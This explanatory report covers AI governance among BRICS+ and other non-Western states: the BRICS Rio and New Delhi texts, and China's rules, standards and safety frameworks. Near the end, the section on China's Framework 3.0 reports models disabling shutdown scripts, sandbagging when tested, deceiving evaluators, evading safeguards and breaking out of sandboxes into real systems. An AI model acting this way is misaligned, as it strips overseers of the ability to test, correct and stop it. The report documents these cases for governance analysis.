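# AI governance and alignment proposals from BRICS+ and other non-Western countries

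## What is BRICS+, and what counts as a non-Western approach to AI?

BRICS is a forum of large emerging economies named after the initials of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its leaders meet once a year and publish joint positions on subjects from trade to war and, since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI). BRICS+ means the member states plus the ten partner countries that take part in the group's meetings. Several of these countries write their own AI rules, and some build advanced models. Whether their work amounts to a "non-Western approach" depends on what the group is and what "non-Western" means.

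### Origins and membership

Jim O'Neill, then at Goldman Sachs, coined "BRICs" in 2001 as an investment label for four fast-growing markets, as Chellaney (2026) recounts in *The BRICS at 20*. The four countries' foreign ministers first met in 2006, and their leaders held their first summit in June 2009. South Africa joined in 2011, and the name became "BRICS" with a capital S.

The large expansion began at the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, where the leaders invited six countries: Argentina, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, declined the invitation. In Sputnik's *Argentine Opposition Wants to Reapply for BRICS Membership* (2026), an official from the opposition Justicialist Party said the party would reapply if it returned to power. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the UAE joined in January 2024, and Indonesia joined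 in January 2025.

In October 2024, BRICS leaders meeting in Kazan, Russia, created the lesser status of partner country. Belarus, Bolivia, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, Uganda, Uzbekistan and Vietnam all became partners during 2025. Countries are still seeking membership. Ghana's foreign minister announced on 6 October 2026 that the cabinet had approved an application, according to Pulse Ghana's *5 African countries that have joined BRICS as member or partner countries* (2026).

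Sources count either ten or eleven BRICS members, depending on whether they include Saudi Arabia. Successive chairs of the group have listed the kingdom as a member, but it had not formally accepted its 2023 invitation by mid-September 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *Why Saudi Arabia engages with BRICS without formally joining it* (2026). The Tribune's *Saudi foreign minister arrives in New Delhi for BRICS Summit* (2026) reports that the minister attended that month's summit on behalf of an invited country, but also lists Saudi Arabia among eleven members. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, counted ten members in late November. BRICS Brasil's *Frequently Asked Questions about the BRICS*, on the website of Brazil's 2025 presidency, gives the number as ten and then names eleven countries.

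BRICS+ seems to be most accurately counted as ten members plus Saudi Arabia, an invited state that chairs treat as a member. According to The Indian Express, Saudi Arabia has reasons to leave its status unresolved, because it depends on American weapons and is negotiating technology and civil nuclear agreements with Washington that formal membership could complicate.

If Saudi Arabia is counted, BRICS has nearly half of the world's people and about 40% of its output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, its share of output is about 28% ($29.2 trillion of $105.4 trillion), according to *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai.

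### How the group decides

BRICS has no founding treaty, no budget of its own and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates each January, and the country holding it organises and pays for that year's meetings. India held it in 2026, and China takes over in 2027. Decisions need consensus. To admit a member, for instance, the leaders' envoys (the "sherpas") study the request, the foreign ministers decide whether to forward it to the leaders, and the leaders must all agree. A candidate needs good relations with every existing member and must not impose unilateral sanctions.

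Partners have a lower status than members. They are invited to sessions of the summit and of the foreign ministers' meetings, and to other meetings only if the members consent. They may endorse the group's declarations, according to BRICS Brasil, but they do not have to. A BRICS text on AI therefore does not necessarily represent the position of partners such as Malaysia or Nigeria.

Two meetings in 2026 show how consensus works in the group. In May the foreign ministers met in Delhi while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel. Iran wanted the group to condemn the war, and it accused the UAE, a fellow member, of taking a direct part in operations against it. The ministers could not agree on a joint statement, so India released a chair's statement that recorded "differing views among some members", as The Straits Times reported in *BRICS talks end without joint statement, exposing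 divisions over war in Iran* (2026). In September the leaders unanimously adopted a declaration, but the passages that Singh (2026) quotes in *BRICS adopts joint declaration, urges 'maximum restraint' in Mideast* express "deep concern" and call for restraint, which is much weaker than the condemnation Iran had sought.

All members also have to agree on anything BRICS says about AI. China and India are rivals, as are Egypt and Ethiopia, and Chellaney sees a split among the founders too, with Brazil and India mostly wanting to reform existing international institutions and China and Russia wanting to challenge the US-led order. Wording that all of them accept will tend to be general. The group also has no means of enforcing it. A BRICS declaration is a political commitment, not regulation, and it binds a company only if a member state writes the same thing into its own law. It is still worth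 reading closely as evidence of what a very mixed set of governments can agree on.

### The terms of the debate

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals, and respect the limits, that its designers or users intend. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass and the assistant deletes the test, that is an alignment failure, because the assistant has followed the literal request but not the programmer's intention. Designers, users and governments can intend different things, and the definition doesn't settle whose intentions should count, which is where the dispute over values begins. For example, a chatbot that declines a political question because the law of its home country requires it to may be aligned with its developer's wishes but unhelpful to the person asking.

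*AI safety* is the broader work of preventing harm from AI systems, whether from misuse, error or loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down a system. Testing a model before release to see whether it will help someone make a biological weapon is safety work, even if the model would be following its user's instructions exactly.

*AI governance* refers to the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. One example is a law that requires developers to report serious accidents.

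A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it has long since been surpassed. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour, are public. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. If a frontier model is also open-weight, no developer or government can recall the copies people have downloaded.

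### Where alignment research grew up

The main Western AI laboratories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All belong to American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. These laboratories, along with non-profit groups and university teams around the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Oxford, are commonly judged to have produced most of the alignment research that the field treats as standard, though this report has no precise figure for their share.

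Access to models is part of the explanation. Many alignment experiments require retraining a large model or inspecting its internal workings, and for years only a few American firms could do this with the strongest models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the paper that brought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to modern neural networks. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the main system to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to make its language models follow instructions, which made the technique commercially useful as well as relevant to safety and gave the laboratories good reason to invest in it.

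Another reason is that founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had worried publicly about advanced AI, and a few wealthy donors, mostly American, funded independent groups when few universities worked on the problem. "Alignment" in this sense is also a term from one English-speaking circle, so a search for it may miss a Chinese engineer working on "controllable" AI or a Brazilian lawyer working on accountability, even though they may be addressing a related problem. Access to models has since become less of a barrier, because a laboratory in São Paulo or Shanghai can now experiment on a strong open-weight model that it did not train.

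### Who was in the room in 2023

Two diplomatic processes of 2023 set much of the vocabulary that governments still use for advanced AI. Wealthy democracies led both.

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under the process, the G7 agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. No BRICS country belongs to the G7, so none had a vote on the text, though India, Brazil and Indonesia attended the Hiroshima summit as guests. Japan left out South Africa, a usual guest, for not imposing sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, according to Africanews' *Comoros president attends the G7 summit in Hiroshima* (2023).

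In May 2024 supporters of the process set up a Friends Group, which any sympathetic country could join. The group had 57 countries and one region by October 2025, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and 66 countries and regions by March 2026. It has no compulsory requirements. Its action plan for 2026 consists of voluntary steps, and companies that accept the code can choose whether to report on how they apply it, through a framework on the website of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies.

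The British government convened the second process, a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short political text about frontier models, the signatories warned of deliberate misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to support shared research but accepted that each country's approach might differ with its circumstances and laws. Britain also launched what it called the world's first AI safety institute at the summit, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.

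Attendance did not follow the line between BRICS and the rest:

| Country | At Bletchley, November 2023 | In the Hiroshima Friends Group, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| India | yes | yes |
| Indonesia | yes | yes |
| UAE | yes | yes |
| Brazil | yes | no |
| China | yes | no |
| Saudi Arabia (invited to BRICS) | yes | no |
| Egypt | no | yes |
| Ethiopia | no | no |
| Iran | no | no |
| Russia | no | no |
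| South Africa | no | no |

Among the partners, Nigeria was in both, and Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam were only in the Friends Group. Brazil has since moved closer to the group. It sent an observer to the group's Tokyo meeting in March 2026, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Jiang places the Hiroshima process within a US and European effort to write the world's AI rules that leaves emerging economies on the margin. This is a fair account of who drafted the texts, but it fits less well with what came after, since four BRICS members chose to join the Friends Group without legal pressure. The Bletchley summit is even harder to describe as exclusively Western, because China accepted a text that named alignment as a matter of international concern. That also counts against the idea that only Western governments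 take the problem seriously. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Economic Diplomacy*, later summits were held in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 with India as co-host, and in Delhi in February 2026, so a BRICS member has hosted a series that Britain began. The rival preference for United Nations bodies, or for the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is a separate and later development.

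### What "non-Western" can and cannot mean

The label bundles geography, political alliance, intellectual tradition and technology, and these come apart as soon as one looks at particular cases.

Japan and Singapore are Asian countries with long philosophical traditions of their own, but their diplomacy is mostly aligned with the West. Both have imposed sanctions on Russia, which goes against the BRICS criteria for admission. Japan founded the Hiroshima process, and Singapore belongs to its Friends Group and attended the Bletchley summit. It would be odd to call Japan's G7 diplomacy a non-Western alternative, but just as odd to exclude a Singaporean project on South-East Asian languages because of its government's diplomatic alignment.

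People are harder to classify than states. Suppose two colleagues at a British university were both born in Chengdu. One argues from Confucian ethics that an AI system's duties should depend on its social role, while the other studies why reward models break down under heavy optimisation. Only the first colleague's work draws on a Chinese tradition. An Indian-born researcher at an American company may bring a perspective that her colleagues lack, but the company owns the model, pays for the computing power and decides what she can publish. Classifying research by birthplace would misplace her work and count much of Silicon Valley's output as Asian.

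The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its Falcon models on chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and the US government can restrict the export of such chips. Depending on a foreign supplier limits the institute's independence and can limit a country's freedom of action, but it is little evidence of where an idea came from. Excluding every developer that uses American chips would also rule out far too much, including DeepSeek, which trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips.

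From here on, "non-Western" describes proposals, not people. A proposal counts if the institution behind it is outside the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, with Russia and Belarus grouped with BRICS+. It also counts, wherever its author works, if its argument rests on a moral or legal tradition from outside those countries. The author's nationality and the maker of the chips don't affect whether a proposal counts. Japanese and Singaporean proposals qualify, and their governments' place in the G7-led process is noted where it matters. This definition groups proposals that may have nothing else in common, such as a Chinese refinement of RLHF and an Ubuntu-based critique written in Oxford.

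## What have the BRICS governments agreed about AI?

The BRICS governments have agreed one detailed text on AI, the *Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which their leaders adopted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Before that, they had given AI a few lines in longer summit documents, and since then they have mostly referred back to the statement.

### From a study group to a statement

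The group's work on AI started with research cooperation. At the Johannesburg summit in August 2023, China's president, Xi Jinping, announced that the members had agreed to launch an AI study group within the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, a joint research body for telecommunications. According to Jiang, the study group covers key technologies, algorithms, standards and applications.

In their declaration at the Kazan summit in October 2024, the leaders described AI as a source of new opportunities for development, supported a key role for the United Nations (UN) in governing it, and agreed to keep consulting one another, partly through the Institute. Russia, the host, wanted to go further than this. Jiang reports that it proposed a set of AI ethics guidelines and a data governance framework for the Global South, and invited the other members to work on common AI rules. Neither proposal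 seems to have become a joint text, since Jiang's table of AI governance documents lists only one for BRICS as a group, the 2025 Rio statement.

Under Brazil's 2025 presidency, BRICS leaders released a separate statement on AI on 6 July, as Cardoso (2025) reported for Brazil's public news agency in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI*. The leaders also mention the statement in their longer summit declaration (BRICS, 2025), alongside a framework on climate finance and a partnership against diseases with social causes. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the summit that AI must not be "a privilege for the few" or a tool of manipulation for millionaires, according to D’Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*.

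The foreign ministers next met on 26 September 2025, alongside the UN General Assembly (BRICS, 2025, joint media statement). India chaired the meeting as the incoming presidency. The ministers meet there every year, so members can regularly compare positions at the UN, the institution they want in charge of AI.

### What the Rio statement contains

The BRICS leaders' guidelines consist of a short preamble and 21 short paragraphs grouped under five titles. Each paragraph has a slogan for a heading.

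The first title covers multilateralism, legitimacy and digital sovereignty. The leaders want the UN at the centre of global AI governance, with regional and other bodies in "complementary roles". They want to avoid fragmentation and duplication of global efforts "at all costs", which is about the strongest language in the document. They argue that the growing number of governance initiatives may widen a "legitimacy gap". They don't name these initiatives, but the G7's Hiroshima process is an obvious candidate.

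Digital sovereignty here means the right of every country to write its own AI rules, build its own research capacity and pursue technological autonomy. This is in tension with the leaders' wish to avoid "regulatory fragmentation", because eleven countries writing their own rules will tend to write different ones. The leaders' proposed remedy seems to be interoperable standards, technical rules that let systems built under different laws work together.

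On market regulation, data governance and access to technology, BRICS leaders say that all countries have the right to develop and use AI, whatever their level of development. They want cooperation to ease access to AI technology and "critical components" and to remove financial barriers to research. These components presumably include advanced chips, whose export the United States restricts, though the leaders don't name any country.

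The BRICS governments encourage open-source development because it helps countries build their own skills and lets outside researchers examine and audit AI systems. They add the condition "in line with national policies and priorities", so a member could keep its best models closed without violating the text. They also want copyright holders to be protected against unauthorised use of their work by AI developers and to be paid fairly, which is hard to combine with open sharing of training data. They want public authorities and UN agencies to help draft technical standards, and they object to standards that shut smaller companies and developing economies out of a market.

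The leaders discuss labour in the part on equity and sustainable development. They accept that AI may create jobs but may also displace workers, make work more intense and threaten workers' dignity. They call it "imperative" to safeguard the rights of all workers but propose no particular remedy, such as a retraining fund. In the same part, they ask for better connectivity, want developers to limit AI's energy and water use, and worry that people who rely too heavily on AI may lose some of their ability to think for themselves.

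The fourth title, on ethical and trustworthy AI, covers how systems should behave in more detail than the others. The leaders want tools to find and reduce bias, along with independent audits. They note that women, minorities, people with disabilities, children and the elderly tend to suffer most from biased systems. They also see a risk in datasets that represent some cultures poorly, and they want training data in more languages. They promise a "harmonious human-machine relationship" in which people keep "ultimate authority".

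BRICS leaders come closest to the concerns of alignment research when they discuss human oversight, but they address only who should have authority over AI systems. Alignment researchers also ask whether people could keep that authority in practice, for instance over a system that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

### Weapons, long-term risks and AGI

The leaders write in their preamble that the guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", so the agreement does not cover autonomous weapons or AI-assisted targeting. The European Union's AI Act also exempts military systems. The exclusion probably made consensus possible, because BRICS members disagree about autonomous weapons. When the UN General Assembly voted on the subject in December 2023 (resolution 78/241), Russia and India voted against, China abstained and Brazil voted in favour.

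The exclusion makes the guidelines less useful for safety because many dangerous capabilities have both civilian and military uses. For example, BRICS leaders want developers to design systems that help detect and prevent computer attacks. The guidelines would apply if a criminal gang used a model to break into a hospital's network, but arguably not if an army used the same model to do so.

The leaders refer to "both immediate and long-term risks" in their paragraph on safety and trust. In debates about AI safety, "long-term" has often meant catastrophic risks from more capable systems, including loss of control. It could equally mean unemployment or dependence on foreign suppliers. The paragraph's examples don't show which meaning the leaders intended, because they are all present-day misuse: fraud, computer attacks, cybercrime and data manipulation. The leaders also want countries to address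 these risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves each government to decide what counts as a long-term risk and what to do about it.

Five members had accepted more specific wording twenty months earlier in the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to control and alignment. One of the other five members, none of which attended that summit, may have objected to similar language in Rio, or perhaps nobody proposed it. The phrase "long-term risks" is useful mainly because a diplomat who wants to discuss loss of control can cite it and argue that the leaders have already agreed to address the subject.

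The third passage is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under the heading "A Prudent Approach is Needed Towards AGI", BRICS leaders call for ethical research and responsible deployment to speed up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They urge prudence because they say AGI could worsen inequality and create new forms of technological dependence if it is "concentrated in the hands of a few actors".

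They do not define AGI or identify the few actors. Lula's remark about millionaires points to companies and their owners. In a joint statement from the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026), the members' national science academies complained more broadly of concentration in "a few countries and firms". On that reading, the clause could apply to China, a BRICS member. China accounted for 61.1% of AI patent filings in 2022 and the United States for 20.9%, according to Stanford University figures that Jiang cites, while the other BRICS members' shares were low. Patents are a poor guide to who might build AGI first, but they show how uneven the group is.

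Concentration and loss of control are different worries, and they can lead to opposite policies. Spreading the technology, for example by releasing open-weight models, helps if the danger is that a few companies will own AGI. But if the danger is loss of control, every additional copy is another one that somebody has to keep in check. A government can have both worries, as some Western safety researchers do, but the BRICS leaders mentioned only concentration in writing. Still, it is significant that such a mixed group of governments treated AGI as a prospect worth preparing for.

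### What the statement leaves out

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. BRICS leaders set none. They also do not ask for tests of advanced models before release or for reports of serious accidents, and loss of control does not appear anywhere in the statement. For each of these gaps there is a passage that comes fairly near:

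| Missing element | Nearest passage in the Rio statement |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | "Prudent approach" to AGI, with no level of ability at which duties begin |
| Testing of advanced models before release | Independent audits for bias; outside scrutiny of open-source systems; technical standards for safety and reliability |
| Incident reporting | Tools to flag disinformation quickly; system design that helps detect misuse |
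| Loss of control | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" |

The missing technical thresholds matter less than some of the other omissions, because leaders' statements rarely contain them. The Bletchley Declaration, a shorter text, has none either, but it does mention safety testing and problems of control. A BRICS statement could have done the same in a sentence, without creating any obligation. This omission suggests that these risks were not a shared priority in Rio, though it doesn't show that any particular member dismisses them.

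### What the New Delhi Declaration adds

In May 2026, the BRICS foreign ministers could not agree on a joint text, so India issued a chair's statement. It described AI as a major opportunity for growth and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration, which the leaders adopted on 12 September, used very similar wording. AI seems to have been one of the easier subjects for the group to agree on that year.

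The declaration has 140 paragraphs. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026) quotes its main passage on AI at length. In that passage, the leaders call for cooperation on access, safety, reliability, energy efficiency, trustworthy technology and reducing potential risks. The Rio statement already covered all of these in some form. The passage contains no threshold or testing requirement and does not mention AGI.

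The leaders also committed to implementing the Rio statement. Hindustan Times' *Brics leaders vow crackdown on ‘scam compounds’* describes this as the declaration's central AI commitment. This wording is stronger than in Rio, where the leaders wrote only that members "should" apply the guidelines. It is hard to tell what implementation would involve, because many of the guidelines are aspirations and the press accounts of the declaration mention no timetable and no body to check progress.

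The Delhi declaration is more specific about projects than about rules, though most of the projects are at an early stage. The leaders welcomed a network of start-up incubators and agreed to consider a start-up innovation fund, which "remains conceptual", according to Abrar (2026), in *Brics bets on AI, startups as India pushes innovation-led growth agenda*. They noted a proposal for a shared repository of digital public infrastructure (common systems for services such as identity and payments). In diplomatic language, "noting" a proposal acknowledges it without the support that "welcoming" it implies. They also welcomed a discussion paper on AI and the green economy, and supported annual cybersecurity exercises for the financial sector, as The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) reports. They backed "safe, ethical, and human-centred" use of AI in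 education, in the words of Mukherjee (2026), in *Brics calls for safe, ethical AI use in education, backs academic mobility*.

The leaders also changed how they write about sovereignty. In Rio they mostly defended each country's right to its own rules and technology. In New Delhi they wanted to deepen BRICS cooperation towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem", according to Mint. This sounds more like a joint project, although the leaders did not explain whether the group as a whole or each member would be self-reliant. For most members, relying less on American suppliers could mean relying more on Chinese ones.

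WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation, does not appear in the AI passages that the Indian press quotes. Governments had signed its founding agreement only two months earlier. The leaders did praise the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and they congratulated India on its AI Impact Summit in February. Endorsing WAICO would have required the consent of India, which Jiang describes as wary of dominant technological powers from both East and West. It would also have been awkward to reconcile with the Rio language about avoiding duplication.

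### Which bodies carry the work?

BRICS has a few AI centres and networks but no AI agency. Most public information about these centres and networks covers their launch and mandate.

The BRICS Institute of Future Networks has the longest connection with AI, through the 2023 study group. Jiang says it conducts joint research but does not name a paper, standard or dataset it has produced.

The China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center is a Chinese initiative that opened on 19 July 2024. In January 2025 it launched a platform in Shanghai for matching companies with partners, transferring technology and training people. The same study gives no figures for companies matched or people trained. It comes from a university in Shanghai and is sympathetic to BRICS cooperation, so it would probably have reported such figures if they were impressive. A more general industrial centre in Xiamen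 has a little more to show, having run training programmes in digital skills and intelligent manufacturing and set up a scholarship.

The AI Alliance Network is a Russian project that President Vladimir Putin announced at a Moscow conference in December 2024. It brings together national AI associations from Brazil, China, India, Russia and South Africa, and some from countries outside BRICS, such as Serbia. Its declared aims are joint research, work on regulation and easier access to one another's markets. It is not an official BRICS body, and any results are much harder to document than its aims.

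None of these bodies includes model testing in its declared mandate. They exist to promote industry, training and research, so even if they worked perfectly, they would do little to check whether a powerful model is safe. Jiang also identifies practical obstacles to deeper cooperation. Only about 55% of Ethiopians had electricity in 2022, while access was almost universal in the other member countries. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE depend heavily on Western technology and want to keep their access to it, while sanctions have forced Russia and Iran to look for substitutes. A country that has accepted American security conditions in return for chips would find it difficult to share computing power with one under American sanctions.

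### Are the declarations empty?

The BRICS leaders set no deadlines for their AI commitments, assigned no budget and gave nobody the job of checking compliance. Their 2025 Rio statement makes a goal subject to national laws, policies or priorities four times. A member could truthfully claim to be following the statement without changing anything it does. In 2026, the leaders' main AI commitment was to implement the Rio statement.

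The usual reply to critics is that the texts are meant as diplomacy, not regulation. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, argue that the group is less interested in creating a regulator with authority over its members than in aligning principles for joint action in international forums. The Rio statement supports this reading. In its last paragraph, BRICS leaders promise to seek a common position, coordinate across international forums and help get the UN's scientific panel on AI and its global dialogue working. Agreed language can help with this, because a delegate at the UN can repeat a sentence that eleven governments have already approved. There is also some continuity between presidencies. Indian and Chinese officials agreed to cooperate as the chairs of 2026 and 2027, according to El Ciudadano's *BRICS Nations Develop Unified Approaches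 for AI Regulation*.

It is harder to show that the coordination has changed anything. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, seven weeks after Rio, but without a vote, so there is no record of whether BRICS members would have voted together. Most other developing countries also wanted the two bodies, which might have been created in the same form if BRICS had said nothing. Members split three ways in the 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, but that vote came before the Rio statement and was on a subject the leaders later excluded, so it is weak evidence of how they would vote on civilian AI. A contested UN vote on civilian AI in which members gave up different national positions to vote together would be better evidence that the coordination has an effect.

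The criticism that the BRICS declarations on AI are empty is largely right about safety but too strong about diplomacy. The members have kept a common position on the UN and on access to technology through two summits, even while some of them were on opposite sides of a war. Agonnoude and colleagues also suggest steps that would be easier to verify than another declaration: a shared platform for aligning standards, faster mutual recognition of certificates, and a joint language model for the languages of the Global South. Mutual recognition would be the hardest, because each government would have to trust another's judgement that a system is safe.

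## How does China regulate AI safety, and which institutions work on it?

China has no comprehensive AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, governs AI through binding measures for particular kinds of service, technical standards that set tests for complying with those measures, and a non-binding safety framework that a standards committee rewrites every year. Most of the binding duties concern what AI services show to the public. Loss of control appears mainly in the non-binding framework, though that has begun to change.

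### The binding rules

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to models that a company only trains and tests internally. A provider must obtain its training data lawfully, uphold "core socialist values" and keep its service from producing banned content, such as pornography, ethnic hatred and incitement to overthrow the state. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any general chatbot could, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

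Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished these rules, and released several major products once the rules took effect, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. So Beijing is willing to delay a popular technology, although it seems to have been concerned mainly with content at the time.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, with one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata label.

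Rules on human-like services, such as virtual companions, followed on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules.

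Chinese regulators have most recently turned to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Under the policy, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, founder of the consultancy Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

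### How standards turn rules into tests

A duty to uphold core socialist values is too vague for an engineer to test, but the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) provides more detail. Its basic security requirements for generative AI, first published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard, list 31 risks in five groups: violation of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine.

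To show that a model is acceptable, the provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, many of which are about Chinese politics, history and culture. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse all political questions.

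The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that wants to pass the CAC's assessment has good reason to follow it. None of the 31 risks in the standard concerns a model escaping its operators' control.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this arrangement as deliberate. After its generative AI rules, the CAC did not rush to issue more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's technical work. The CAC still uses binding measures, as the rules on human-like services show, but standards are quicker to revise.

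### One risk through three versions of the framework

TC260 also writes the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is much broader than the generative AI standard. In each version, the committee classifies AI risks, proposes technical countermeasures for each class, and adds governance measures and advice for developers and users.

The framework is not law. Wen Yuheng, who works on AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies, in a state television interview carried in Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Its ideas can also become firmer later because, as the South Korean site OhmyNews explains in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, national standards draw on the framework, industry rules draw on the standards, and companies apply those rules.

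**Version 1.0** came out in September 2024. SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, provides an English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 listed loss of control among the ethical risks. It could not rule out that an AI system would one day obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The countermeasure was only that systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, should have effective emergency controls. Such controls might stop a malfunctioning system in a power station, but they are poorly suited to a system that has already copied itself elsewhere.

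In **Version 2.0**, published in September 2025, TC260 described the scenario more specifically, as one in which AI might suddenly make an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. TC260 added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to its governing principles, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival. The committee also introduced principles for grading risks, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes, and principles for trustworthy AI that included ultimate human control.

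But ultimate human control is a goal, and developers would still have to work out how to achieve it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar gap in the treatment of open-source models. TC260 warned that these models could make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its countermeasure was little more than a call to assess more rigorously how security flaws spread from one model to others.

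**Version 3.0**, released in September 2026, treats some risks as present that the framework previously treated as future. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists unexpected behaviour among the faults of today's models. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives cases from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, while others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. In another case, models broke out of their isolated environment and into real outside systems to improve a test score. TC260 names no company, but this last case fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

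In the preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can predict and control. TC260 also keeps the older scenario, in which AI escapes human control altogether, as a "secondary" risk, one that arises from AI's wider effects on society.

The countermeasures are now specific enough for an engineer to check. In an appendix on agents, TC260 asks organisations to give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and to require human approval for high-risk operations. It also asks them to withdraw an agent's credentials and shut down any leftover processes when they retire it. OhmyNews compares this to managing staff, from hiring to departure. These measures should work quite well against an agent that oversteps because nobody limited its access, but less well against a model that can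 mislead the person approving its requests, which is the harder problem in alignment research.

Testing also lags behind the text. In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same article that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

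### What *anquan* covers

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Translators have to choose one of the English words or use both, as in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. A Chinese document on "AI safety" may therefore treat accidents, hacking, national security and public order as one topic.

Version 3.0 covers a broad range of risks. According to OhmyNews, they include content that threatens ideological security, "cognitive warfare" and damage to cultural diversity. TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a threat to the supply chain, in the same chapter on inherent risks as models that resist being shut down.

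Critics object that this makes "safety" partly political. Under the content rules, a chatbot would very probably fail a safety test for giving a frank account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square and pass for refusing to answer. A good overall score could then mean that a model is hard to misuse, that it complies with censorship rules, or both. Similarly, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* that official talk of "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

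According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, found that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law, policy and values.

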